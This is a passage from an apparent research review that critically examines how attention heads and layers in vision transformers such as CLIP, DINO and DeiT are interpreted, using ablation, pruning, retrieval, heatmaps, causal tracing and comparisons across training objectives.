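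The paper also doesn't specify how models without a text encoder label a bird. With CLIP, one compares the image representation with the text vectors for the two classes. For the other models, one could either use the alignment maps to carry the remaining contributions into CLIP space and compare them with the same text vectors, or train a linear classifier on each model's own image representation. The paper calls its method "zero-shot", which suggests the alignment maps, although the word may only mean that correcting the model required no training. The accuracies suggest a classifier. DINOv2 scores 96.7% on its worst group and CLIP 50.7%, and a translation that imitates CLIP's representation would be unlikely to beat CLIP by that much.

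The choice matters because the training of a classifier determines how much weight it gives the background. Yeo and colleagues list a Waterbirds split of 4,795 images, only 240 of which have a mismatched background. A classifier trained on such images would learn to rely on the background, so that reliance would come partly from the classifier rather than the vision transformer. Either way, the size of DINO's improvement isn't directly comparable with CLIP's.

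### Background, or a link between background and bird

Even if ablating a head clearly improves accuracy on Waterbirds, this doesn't confirm that the head encodes the named feature. Yeo and colleagues argue that a list of places can't show whether a head encodes the background itself or an association between backgrounds and kinds of bird. Ablating the head would help with images of birds on mismatched backgrounds in both cases, but it would harm CLIP's ability to recognise the background only if the head encodes the background itself.

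Part of their evidence is that the heads behind CLIP's errors matter less for recognising backgrounds than the head that ranks first on that task. They also asked CLIP to name the bird and the background together, with phrases such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean", and ablating the error-related heads reduced performance only slightly. Heatmaps for the suspected association heads covered both the bird and its surroundings. They then scored each word in the image captions by how much it contributed to the match with these heads, and words for both the bird and the background scored highly.

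A simpler explanation is that the association is in the text encoder. The name "waterbird" contains the word "water", so its text vector may well lie partly along the direction for water scenes, and a head that encodes only water would then raise the "waterbird" score. The small drop on the joint task would also occur if several heads encoded backgrounds redundantly. Repeating the experiment with class names that don't mention a habitat, such as "gull" and "sparrow", would help separate these explanations. The objection to the labels holds in any case, because a phrase list doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

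Yeo and colleagues built a correction method on this idea, called Locate-Then-Correct. It mean-ablates the heads associated with errors and then amplifies the heads associated with correct answers. For the amplification, GPT-4o lists visual differences between the classes, and subtracting the text vectors of the two descriptions gives a direction $u$. Each selected head output $z$ becomes

$$z + \frac{\langle z, u\rangle}{\langle u, u\rangle}\,u$$

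which doubles the part of $z$ that lies along $u$. If there are several directions, the method repeats the step for each. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds:

| Intervention | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Ablating heads chosen by TextSpan label | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, ablation only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, amplification only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
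| Locate-Then-Correct, both steps | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both steps on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

The full Locate-Then-Correct method clearly beats ablation by TextSpan label, but most of its advantage comes from amplification. When both methods only ablate, they score about the same in the base and huge models, and ablation by label scores 10 points higher in the large model. Locate-Then-Correct ablates only one head in the large model, so TextSpan's labels probably led to useful heads that it missed. Locate-Then-Correct also needs group labels for bird and background, which TextSpan does not. With predicted instead of true background labels, the full method scored 61.8%, 75.5% and 73.7%.

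The results in the TextSpan row also differ between studies. For ViT-L/14 with heads chosen by label, Gandelsman and colleagues reported 72.9%, *From Weights to Concepts* obtained 68.0%, and Yeo and colleagues obtained 61.8%. This 11-point spread is almost half the improvement that Gandelsman and colleagues reported. The intact model scored between 44.5% and 47.9% in all three studies, so the starting point explains little of the difference. Someone has to read the lists and decide which heads count as location heads, and Yeo and colleagues warn that evaluators may disagree.

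### Animals and occupations

If the heads encoded only the background, removing them should also help in other tasks where the background misleads CLIP. The CounterAnimal dataset shows animals in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass, and the model must choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Yeo and colleagues found that ablating heads selected by their TextSpan labels lowered accuracy on the uncommon images in all three models, from 54.8% to 52.6%, 66.1% to 62.5% and 72.7% to 71.4%. It also widened the accuracy gap between common and uncommon surroundings. Perhaps these heads also carry information that helps to tell animals apart. Waterbirds wouldn't reveal this, because it requires only a choice between two kinds of bird. Locate-Then-Correct reused the heads it had found on Waterbirds and raised accuracy by between 0.2 and 1.1 points, but it also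 amplified other heads.

The gender test used generated images of men and women in the same occupation and measured the difference in CLIP's accuracy between the two. For the ten worst occupations in ViT-B/16, the difference was 74 percentage points. Ablating heads chosen by their TextSpan labels reduced it to 42.2, and Locate-Then-Correct reduced it to 10.0. However, applying both steps of Locate-Then-Correct to random heads reduced it to 30.5, which was better than ablation by label, and the same was true in the other two models. An accuracy difference can shrink just because the model gets worse at recognising the group it recognised better, so a smaller difference is weak evidence that the heads encoded gender unless accuracy does not fall for either group.

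### Editing the final sum and changing the computation

In these CLIP experiments, the researchers let the model process the image normally and then changed some terms in the final sum, so later heads and MLP blocks still received the original outputs of the ablated heads. Removing a head while the network runs would instead change the tokens that every later component receives.

Suppose a location head adds 0.4 directly to the score for "waterbird", and a later head also uses its output. If the later head adds another 0.2 in response to that output, removing the first head during the computation lowers the score by 0.6. If the later head instead compensates for the removal by adding 0.3 more than usual, the score falls by only 0.1. Removing only the first head's direct contribution from the final sum lowers the score by 0.4 in both cases.

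The difference can be large. For CLIP's layer 9 neurons, the study of second-order effects found that editing the final sum lowered accuracy much more than recomputing the later layers did. The Waterbirds studies don't make this comparison for heads. For heads in the last layer, the two interventions should give nearly the same result, because only one MLP block follows them. Several of ViT-L/14's location heads are in layers 21 and 22, and the last layer is 23, so later layers could compensate at least somewhat.

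The appropriate intervention depends on the question. An engineer who wants a better bird classifier can deploy the edited sum, and its measured accuracy is then the accuracy of the deployed system. But as a test of whether CLIP needs a head to recognise places, the edited sum can understate the head's importance because it ignores the head's effects through later layers, or overstate it because it prevents those layers from compensating.

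### Pruning heads by consistency score

Madasu and colleagues tested heads in a way that does seem to change the computation. They set a head's attention weights to zero, which makes its output zero and passes the change on to later layers. Unlike mean ablation, this also removes whatever the head adds to every image alike. They pruned either all the heads with the top Concept Consistency Score of 5 or all those with a score of 0 or 1, and measured zero-shot accuracy on several datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of ten kinds of object, Food-101 contains dishes, and Country-211 asks in which country someone took a photograph. Three of the six models show the range of results:

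| Model | Heads pruned (high, low) | Dataset | Intact | High-score heads pruned | Low-score heads pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 10, 4 | CIFAR-10 | 78.10 | 63.93 | 76.44 |
| | | Food-101 | 88.73 | 76.35 | 87.36 |
| | | Country-211 | 22.81 | 10.72 | 21.79 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 13, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 82.82 | 78.91 | 75.38 |
| | | Food-101 | 86.63 | 67.54 | 81.40 |
| | | Country-211 | 20.45 | 7.49 | 16.87 |
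| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 21, 3 | CIFAR-10 | 88.29 | 86.48 | 88.19 |
| | | Food-101 | 91.02 | 86.45 | 90.35 |
| | | Country-211 | 26.41 | 16.38 | 25.66 |

Pruning the high-score heads usually does more damage, but it also removes more heads. For a fairer comparison, Madasu and colleagues pruned the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the high-score group. Averaged over five random draws, this did consistently less damage on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food-101. The same was true for finding videos that match a text. The difference was smaller in the larger models, where other heads may carry the same information.

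On CIFAR-10, however, pruning the low-score heads hurt more in three of the six models. In ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, pruning six low-score heads lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, while pruning 13 high-score heads lowered it by only 3.9. On Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, pruning either group slightly raised accuracy in both large models. So a task can depend heavily on heads with incoherent phrase lists and not need some heads with coherent ones.

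To test whether heads have the roles their labels name, which general accuracy can't show, Madasu and colleagues pruned high-scoring heads by label. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, removing the heads labelled "Locations" lowered accuracy on Country-211 from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads with unrelated labels such as "Animals" had little effect. Their catalogue lists only one top-scoring head for each of these two labels in this model, so the comparison appears to be between single heads. This result is the most direct support here for the claim that removing a head harms recognition of the feature in its label more than removing another head does. The support would be stronger if removing the animal head also harmed animal recognition more than removing the location head did.

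A second comparison, on CIFAR-10, is less convincing. In ViT-B/32, pruning object heads lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 86.02%, compared with 87.02% for location heads and 87.22% for colour heads. The catalogue for OpenAI's version of this model lists three top-scoring object heads, two location heads and one colour head, so the losses increase with the number of heads removed. The starting accuracy of 87.6% also differs from the 75.68% in the paper's main results for the same model and dataset.

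The paradox in the paper's title is that the heads most useful for performance also amplify social bias. As evidence, Madasu and colleagues had CLIP retrieve faces for 104 occupations and measured how strongly the most over-represented group dominated the top results. Pruning high-score heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered this skew on the FairFace dataset from 64.61 to 55.55 for race and from 40.19 to 38.21 for gender. The paper describes the reduction as consistent, but racial skew rose slightly in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, from 59.28 to 59.75, and gender skew in ViT-B/16 rose from 0.81 to 2.03 on a second dataset.

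These bias tests lack a random control, which they need. If pruning makes CLIP worse at matching faces to occupations in general, the top results will look more like a random sample and the skew will fall. This is quite possible, since the same ViT-B/16 lost 14 points on CIFAR-10.

### Retrieval in the model's own space

Image retrieval tests a role without removing any components. Gandelsman and colleagues compare two images $I$ and $I'$ using only one head's contributions, with the dot product $\langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I),\, c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I')\rangle$. In their examples, the nearest images found using a colour head contain other black-and-white objects, and those found using a counting head contain two objects, like the original image.

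Balasubramanian and colleagues do the same with a group $C_p$ of components that are specific to a feature $p$:

$$z_p(I) = \sum_{i \in C_p} c_i(I), \qquad \mathrm{sim}_p(I, I') = \cos\big(z_p(I),\, z_p(I')\big)$$

Given an image of a ball with a spiral on it, searching with the pattern components returns images of other spirals, and searching with the shape components returns images of other round things. Retrieval is useful for DINO and DINOv2 because the alignment maps affect only the choice of components, and these models' translated descriptions are hard to check otherwise.

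Both studies show only a few retrieved images for selected references and report no success rate. A head that retrieves pairs of objects might also respond to a symmetrical layout, and four images aren't enough to tell. With images labelled for several features, one could measure how often the retrieved images share the named feature and how often they share the other labelled features. Even if they always shared the named feature, this would only show that the contribution contains that information, and the rest of the model might not use it.

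### Token heatmaps and segmentation

A head's contribution is a sum over tokens, so its match with a phrase $t$ is too:

$$t \cdot c_{\text{head}}^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} t \cdot c_{i,l,h}$$

Colouring each patch by its term gives a heatmap. For head 13 of layer 22 in ViT-L/14, the heatmap for the phrase "Photo taken in Paris, France" highlights the Eiffel Tower. This supports the label with evidence that a phrase list can't provide, since a head that responded to the colour of the sky, for example, would highlight other patches. For models without a text encoder, Balasubramanian and colleagues first apply the component's alignment map to each token's term.

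To test heatmaps on a larger scale, both studies added up the contributions of many components and checked whether the result outlined the object in the image. Gandelsman and colleagues used 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines. They took the dot product of each token's summed contribution with the phrase for the image's class, subtracted the average heatmap over all classes, and counted every patch above a threshold as part of the object. The scores below are percentages for mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The comparison methods are GradCAM, which uses gradients, and a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that combines gradients with attention.

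| Model | Decomposition | Chefer, Gur and Wolf | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.5 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| DeiT | 52.9 | 47.9 | 46.3 |
| DINO | 48.6 | 45.4 | 43.1 |
| Swin | 43.4 | – | 23.6 |
| MaxViT | 42.4 | – | 17.1 |

The decomposition ranks first for every model. But CLIP's raw attention weights, which don't use a phrase, score 43.8 on the same images. Much of the decomposition's score for CLIP therefore comes from CLIP attending to the main object, and the phrase adds roughly 11 points. The heatmaps also combine many components, so they don't test the role of any particular head.

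Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that the heatmaps are also limited because the tokens in the sum are the component's inputs, not the original image patches. By layer 22, each token has been through 22 rounds of attention and may contain information from anywhere in the image. Vilas and colleagues found, for instance, that many background tokens in supervised models come to encode the object's class. A bright patch shows which token the head took information from, but that information may have come from elsewhere in the image.

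### Causal tracing

Causal tracing follows the influence of a token through the rest of the network. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, apply it to CLIP with three runs for each image and phrase. The first run uses the original image and gives a similarity $s_{\text{original}}$. The second adds random noise to the image and gives a different similarity, $s_{\text{noisy}}$. The third uses the noisy image again, but replaces token $t$ at layer $l$ with its value from the first run, which gives $s_{\text{restored}}$. The causal contribution of that token is the share of the lost similarity that returns:

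$$\Gamma_{l,t} = \frac{s_{\text{restored}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the similarity is 0.30 for the clean image, 0.20 for the noisy one and 0.25 after restoring one token, then $\Gamma$ is 0.5. Kumar S and colleagues compared $\Gamma$ with the overlap between the token's patch and a box around the object that the phrase describes, such as "the lady with the blue shirt". Over 100 samples, the correlation was only 0.062. It was low in every layer but rose slightly towards the last layers. In six larger vision-language models, including versions of LLaVA and Qwen, the correlations ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09.

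This seems to contradict the segmentation results, where the decomposition located objects fairly well. Part of the conflict comes from how Kumar S and colleagues measure overlap. They divide the area shared by the patch and the box by the total area the two cover, so a patch inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. Their main example of a mismatch is a token with a causal contribution of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, which could well be a patch in the middle of the object. They also report influential tokens with no overlap, which the measure doesn't explain. But using this measure across images with boxes of different sizes will weaken any correlation that exists.

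The two methods also measure different things. A heatmap shows which tokens the heads draw on when they add something along a phrase's direction, while causal tracing shows how much of the similarity returns when one token is restored and all the others stay noisy. If the information about the lady's shirt is spread over 20 tokens, restoring any one of them may recover little of the similarity, and restoring a token with general information about the scene may recover more. Vilas and colleagues' background tokens might be tokens of this kind.

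Similarity to a single phrase can also recover for reasons unrelated to the object. Noise makes an image match nearly any description of a photograph less well, so restoring a token that makes the representation less noisy would raise its similarity to both "the lady with the blue shirt" and "the lady with the red shirt". Tracing the difference between the two similarities would cancel the shared part and leave the effect of the colour. Restoring one head's output instead of a token, and measuring the same difference, would test a colour head's role while all the later layers respond to the change.

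## Component roles across training objectives, measured by text projection

In the Waterbirds tests, ablating location components narrowed the background gap in all six models that Balasubramanian and colleagues studied. Contrastive, supervised and self-supervised training may therefore all produce components that carry location information. The models differ more clearly in how widely they spread this information across components.

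### The six-model layer ablation

Balasubramanian and colleagues mean-ablated whole layers cumulatively, one at a time from last to first, and measured ImageNet accuracy after each step. Gandelsman and colleagues had started from the first layer. Once all layers are ablated, every image has the same representation and gets the same label, which is correct for only 0.1% of images.

In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy dropped to zero once the last few layers were replaced with their average outputs. In DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were replaced. MaxViT lost almost no accuracy when its last four layers were replaced. In all six models, the first few layers contributed little directly to the output. The study tested one checkpoint per model and gave no error bars, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference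 between the two groups is large.

Sorting the models by objective and data shows what separates the groups:

| Training objective | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on a larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive image-text | none | CLIP: fast drop |
| Supervised classification | DeiT, Swin, MaxViT: slow decline | none |
| Self-supervised | DINO: slow decline | DINOv2: fast drop |

The training objective alone does not appear to determine the shape of the curve. If it did, DINO and DINOv2 should look alike. Instead, DINO behaves like DeiT, which has the same architecture and training images, even though DINO trained without labels. DINOv2 behaves like CLIP despite training without captions.

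This doesn't prove that the data are the cause. Two cells are empty, and the only row with models in both columns compares DINO with a later method that uses smaller patches. A cleaner test would train DINO on both kinds of data. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) nearly did this by training Web-DINO models on both ImageNet and a web collection called MC-2B, but it compared them on questions about images rather than by ablating layers. If the data explain the split, ablating layers should make the ImageNet version decline slowly and the web version decline quickly.

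### Other explanations for the split

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that models trained on ImageNet encode features useful for classification redundantly across their layers. Differences in model size or architecture are unlikely explanations, because CLIP, DINOv2, DeiT and DINO are all base-sized and have similar architectures, but differ in how well they tolerate losing layers. Size could still explain why MaxViT tolerates the loss of four layers so well, since each of its many layers is a smaller share of the network.

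The classifier is harder to rule out. Only DeiT, Swin and MaxViT have their own classifier, and the description of the experiment doesn't specify what the other three models used. Suppose an early layer adds $(s, 0)$ and a late layer adds $(0, s)$, where $s$ is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. If the late layer's output is replaced with its mean, a classifier with the direction (0, 1) fails, while one with the direction (1, 1) still labels every image correctly. The same network would seem to have no redundancy with the first classifier and plenty with the second.

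CLIP's text vectors might therefore make its late layers look more essential than a trained classifier would. This explanation fits DINOv2 less well, because DINO also lacks its own classifier and still declines slowly. Training the same kind of linear classifier on all six models would show whether the explanation is correct.

Testing on ImageNet may also favour the four models trained on it. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) describes an earlier study of language models in which the layers that seemed redundant changed substantially with the objective used to find them. Models trained on ImageNet might encode its classes redundantly but keep textures or places in only a few layers. Repeating the ablation with a dataset of scenes would test this.

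### Copies of the same information, or separate shares

A slow decline could mean that the layers are redundant, holding copies of the same information, or that each adds a different piece, with one separating dog breeds and another separating vehicles. Removing the last layer might have little effect in either case. Keeping only a few components is more informative, because those few should be enough if the rest hold copies.

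Basile and colleagues did this with large vision transformers. They kept 5% of the attention heads, about 19 out of 384, set every other contribution to zero, and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They chose the heads whose outputs correlated most with the whole representation, and compared these with random heads. OpenCLIP and BLIP, another image-text model, classified images with text vectors. For DINOv2 and a supervised vision transformer, each class's direction was the average representation of its training images. The average accuracies were:

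| Model | Intact | All heads, nothing else | Best-correlated 5% of heads | Random 5% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| BLIP | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| DINOv2 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Supervised | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

Random heads preserve 55% of the supervised model's accuracy but only 37% of DINOv2's, and the supervised model keeps the larger share on all ten datasets. The two models have the same number of heads and the same type of classifier, so neither explains the difference. Like the layer ablation, this result indicates that class information is spread more widely in the supervised model. However, the models differ in both training objective and training data, so either could account for this.

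The best-correlated heads alone preserve almost all of the accuracy in the two image-text models and about 90% in the other two. Most heads are therefore dispensable for these tasks, even in OpenCLIP and DINOv2, whose smaller versions lost accuracy sharply in the layer ablation. The two results are compatible if the most useful heads are in the last layers, which the layer ablation removes first.

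### Single components in Swin and MaxViT

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that many components encode the same feature in the ImageNet-trained models, but that single components responded only weakly in Swin and MaxViT.

The training objective can't explain why Swin and MaxViT differ from DeiT in this respect, since all three are supervised classifiers trained on ImageNet. That leaves the architecture and the number of components. The image searches suggest that the number matters a great deal. The researchers used 3 of the 65 components (about 4.6%) for DeiT, 9 of 134 (6.7%) for Swin, and 9 of 156 (5.8%) for MaxViT. When measured as a share of components, the gap between DeiT and the other two shrinks from a factor of three to less than one and a half.

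The importance scores should also fall as the number of components grows. If a model had $n$ independent, equal components, the expected correlation would be $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.12 for DeiT, 0.09 for Swin and 0.08 for MaxViT. The number of components alone could therefore explain scores about a third lower in Swin and MaxViT. The paper gives rank correlations but not the scores, so it is unclear whether the actual difference is larger.

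One could test this by summing Swin's components in pairs, which would give 67 units, and scoring each pair. If the pairs responded about as strongly as DeiT's components, the weak responses would mostly result from dividing the model into smaller pieces. If the pairs also responded weakly, windowed attention or patch merging would be a more likely cause.

### What "the same role" could mean

Whether a role appears under two training objectives depends on what counts as two heads having the same role. The heads could be described by similar phrases, rank similarly for a feature, or have the same effect on the output when removed. A test case would be to compare the "Locations" head in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 with the head in DINO's ViT-B/16 that has the highest location score. In Madasu and colleagues' pruning experiment, removing the "Locations" head made CLIP worse at naming countries.

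TextSpan can describe the CLIP head directly, but the DINO head first needs an alignment map, so differences between their phrases might come from the map. DINO has no reference descriptions to check this against. Matching phrases could also be misleading, because the map is trained to bring DINO's translated representation closer to CLIP's. For example, if the DINO head responds to blue sky, which is common in beach photographs, the map may turn its output towards "beach". Requiring identical phrases is also too strict, since "Arizona desert" and "Cyprus" both indicate location. Comparing two CLIP models trained from different random starting values would show how much agreement to expect when the objective is the same.

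*From Weights to Concepts* finds heads with similar specialisations in several vision-language models and calls such heads a fundamental property of these models, whatever their scale or training method. But all of the models were trained on images paired with text, so the finding doesn't cover DINO or DeiT.

**The same ranking.** Both heads could rank first for location in their own models, but some component has to rank first in every model, even one with random weights. The full set of scores is more informative, as in this invented example:

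| Head | Location | Animal | Colour | Score gap for location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP head | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| DINO head | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Location ranks first for both heads, animal second and colour third, but only the CLIP head is specific to location. The DINO head could simply correlate with everything in the representation.

Basile and colleagues provide evidence for this concern. They also selected heads with the score of Balasubramanian and colleagues, which measures correlation only along the directions of a given task. Using this score instead of correlation over the whole representation raised average accuracy only from 0.71 to 0.73 in OpenCLIP, from 0.58 to 0.59 in DINOv2 and from 0.51 to 0.52 in the supervised model. A head can therefore score highly for a task largely because it follows the representation in general. House numbers were an exception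 in OpenCLIP, where accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.57, but not in DINOv2, where it rose from 0.19 to 0.20.

To test the last criterion, that the two heads have the same effect, one would train a linear classifier to name countries from DINO's representation, remove the DINO head, and compare the drop in accuracy with CLIP's. Both drops should also be larger for countries than for an unrelated category such as animals. Even if DINO's accuracy didn't drop, its head might still encode location, because other heads could hold the same information. Removing a group of location heads would reduce this problem. The Waterbirds experiment removed such a group in both CLIP and DINO, but it had no random control.

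*Objects as Addresses* (2026) applies this criterion more carefully, though to a head's attention and not to its effect on the output. The researchers used the same rule to select one head in each model. In 215 scenes, they made the same edit, meant to switch the head's attention from one person to another, and compared it with a control edit of equal size. The pattern they had found in DINOv2 also appeared in most of the other models, including DINOv3. In SigLIP, an image-text model, attention still switched, but they could predict the size of the shift only poorly. SigLIP's head sends about a third of every patch's attention to a single patch, so a rule that finds comparable heads in DINOv2 and DINOv3 may not find one in SigLIP.

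Similar score profiles and similar patterns of losses would together be strong evidence that two heads have the same role. Matching phrases alone would be weak evidence, because of the alignment map. None of these studies reports all three for a CLIP head and a DINO head.

### A comparison that isolates the objective

The most informative experiment would be to train the same vision transformer on the same images with each objective, from several random initializations, then fit the same kind of classifier to every model and repeat the layer ablation. If two DINO runs differed as much as a DINO run and a CLIP run, the objective would not be needed to explain the difference between the DINO and CLIP models.

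Comparing DINO's components directly with CLIP's would add errors from the alignment map only to DINO, because CLIP's components don't need one. Mapping both models into the space of a third, separately trained CLIP model would be fairer.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues carried out the first part of this experiment in *Data or Language Supervision* (2025). They trained CLIP and DINO with the ViT-B/16 architecture for 20 epochs on the same 10 million images from DataComp. Linear classifiers on the two models reached nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO, but CLIP did better on car models (74.7% versus 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% versus 43.0%).

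Even when CLIP and another model train on the same images, their training data differs because CLIP also receives captions. A caption that names a car model provides extra information and is also part of a different loss. Training CLIP on captions that mention only colours, or only places, could help show which differences come from the content of the text.

Liu and colleagues also looked for image pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. CLIP grouped images by object type and written words, while DINO was more sensitive to colour and style. One might have expected DINO to discard colour, because its training distorts the colours of its crops. The same cosine can mean different degrees of similarity in two models, so comparing them with fixed thresholds is less exact than comparing their accuracies.

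These results concern whole image representations, and the researchers did not examine heads or layers. Their two models would still be a good starting point for a component study because the architecture, the images and the ImageNet accuracy already match.

Other recent comparisons control fewer factors. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) compares DeiT-Base with ViT-Base, which has the same architecture, to isolate the training recipe, but both are supervised and their training data differ. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) uses 64 models and 23 datasets to test whether two models that represent one dataset similarly also represent another similarly. It finds that the objective affects this consistency much more than architecture or size does, and that similarities among self-supervised models are the most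 consistent. These findings are compatible with the layer ablation, because two models can represent images similarly even if their layers divide the computation differently. The study also reports that objective, data, architecture and size are often correlated across its models.

### Written words and countries

The most consistently supported difference between objectives is sensitivity to written words. When Liu and colleagues connected their two models to a language model, the CLIP version scored 47.5% on questions that required reading text in images, and the DINO version scored 40.0%. They were about equal on most other questions. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's lowered the overall average only from 41.4% to 40.8%, so the exact form of the image-text loss seems less important.

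Ding and colleagues found a similar difference inside the network. In their circuits for abstract icons, DINO and CLIP had similar patterns across layers, but when the icons contained words, units for written text were much less dominant in DINO than in CLIP. They attribute this to DINO's training without captions. Their DINO and CLIP models also trained on different images, so this explanation needs support from the controlled pair.

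Scale may reduce the difference between training objectives. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) compares contrastive, DINO and masked-autoencoder models of about a billion parameters, all trained on roughly 2 to 2.5 billion web images. It tests whether a layer represents a picture of a written word similarly to photographs of the thing the word names. The contrastive model developed this link in its late layers, while the other two remained near chance. But a DINO model with seven billion parameters, trained without captions, also showed a sharp increase in its late layers. Comparing only the smaller models could suggest that this link requires language supervision.

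The evidence that language supervision produces country-specific features is weaker. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds units in CLIP that respond to landmarks and sporting events from particular countries, and contrasts CLIP with DINOv2. It suggests that language supervision provides knowledge of the world that purely visual training can't. But CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different image collections, and the difference may arise because one collection shows more landmarks. The same objection would apply if CLIP's location heads turned out to have no counterpart in DINOv2.

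*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connects vision models to text differently, through features learned from language models. On average, about five features were active per image for CLIP, nine for DINOv2 and eight for I-JEPA, another self-supervised model. The researchers conclude that the self-supervised models activate more concepts per image. The count doesn't show which heads the concepts come from, and the translation into language-model features might affect the count.

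### Extending text projection to newer models

SigLIP 2 has a text encoder, so its components need no alignment map, but the decomposition requires a change. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) explains that the model has no class token. An extra attention step combines the final patch tokens $h_i$ into one vector, and an MLP block then adds to it. For a single pooling head with attention weights $a_i$, and leaving out constant terms,

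$$u = \sum_i a_i\, W_O W_V\, h_i, \qquad e = u + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(u))$$

where $e$ is the image representation. RepDecompose normally stops at the input of each attention step. No residual connection carries the patch tokens around the pooling step, so stopping there would leave every earlier head with no direct contribution at all. The solution is to treat the pooling weights as fixed. If an earlier head adds $h_{i,c}$ to patch $i$, its contribution to $u$ is $\sum_i a_i W_O W_V h_{i,c}$, with normalisation handled as before. The last MLP block remains a separate term, and its size would show how much of the output this analysis misses. *The Metagame of Interpretability* adapts heatmaps of image patches to SigLIP 2, but doesn't describe its heads.

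DINOv3 also has a text encoder. *DINOv3* reports that the text-aligned version compares well with the original CLIP at matching whole images to text, but is slightly behind SigLIP 2. However, the two additional attention blocks described in *Streamlined Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Detection* sit between the original heads and the text space. Replacing those blocks with a single linear map would probably make image-text matching less accurately, but would allow each head's contribution to the match to be calculated exactly.

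A masked autoencoder would need an alignment map like DINO's. *Reading Between the Layers* found that the masked autoencoder's representation lacks a link between written words and photographs. If so, a description of one of its heads as encoding words would be suspect, because a flexible map could have supplied the link. Using one shared map for all components and testing it on held-out images would reduce that risk.

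## Component roles across training objectives, measured without text

Text projection can describe a component only in phrases that CLIP's text encoder represents well, and it covers only what the component adds directly to the image representation. Both limits make it harder to compare training objectives. For example, an early head that copies information into each patch's token from the patch directly above could matter to every later layer, but captions rarely mention such copying, and the head's direct contribution is close to zero. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found dictionary atoms in middle layers for the space between two objects and for vanishing points, but its annotators needed considerable effort to recognise them. For DINO and masked autoencoders, any phrase also depends on an alignment map.

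One can compute attention weights in every layer without text or an alignment map. They show which patches a head takes information from, but not what information it passes on.

### Attention under six training methods

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest early comparison. It compares six ViT-B/16 models, two from each of three families, on 5,000 ImageNet images. The first family learns from labels or captions. The second, DINO and MoCo v3, learns to match distorted views of the same image, and MoCo v3 also learns to tell those views apart from views of other images. Papers often call this family "contrastive" too, although it uses no captions. The third, masked autoencoders (MAE) and BEiT, learns to reconstruct hidden parts of the image.

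| Family | Models | Class token's average attention, middle to late layers | Heads in the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels or captions | supervised, CLIP | scattered spots that repeat across heads and layers | all long-range |
| Matching views | DINO, MoCo v3 | a blob in the centre | all long-range |
| Reconstruction | MAE, BEiT | varied patterns | short- and long-range |

The central blobs appear because DINO and MoCo v3 attend to the main object, which is usually in the middle of an ImageNet picture. The spots in the supervised model and CLIP have no apparent spatial meaning, yet these models' representations keep improving in the same layers.

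The last column uses attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to:

$$D_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_{ij}\,\|p_i - p_j\|$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$, and $p_i$ is the position of patch $i$ on a square with sides of length 1. A patch that gives half its attention to itself and half to a patch 0.4 away has an average attention distance of 0.2. All six models have many long-range heads in their first layers and shorter distances around layers 3 to 6. In later layers, distances rise again in the first two families but stay lower in the reconstruction models.

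Walmer and colleagues also centred each patch's attention map on that patch and averaged the maps. This revealed heads that attend to a point at a fixed offset, such as one patch above. All six models have these heads. Walmer and colleagues consider them necessary because a vision transformer, unlike a convolutional network, has no built-in way to check how two neighbouring features are arranged. Their presence in all six models shows that they are common, but testing whether they are necessary would require removing them.

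The models also separate objects from backgrounds at similar depths. When the researchers turned attention maps into masks and compared them with hand-drawn outlines, the overlap stopped improving around layers 3 to 6 in every model. The overlap then dropped in the supervised model and CLIP, in the layers where the scattered spots appear. These results use only the best head in each layer, chosen using the outlines, so they don't show how many heads separate objects from backgrounds.

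Training data could explain some of the differences. The supervised model was pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, and CLIP was trained on captioned web images, while DINO and MoCo v3 were trained only on ImageNet-1K.

### View matching against masked reconstruction

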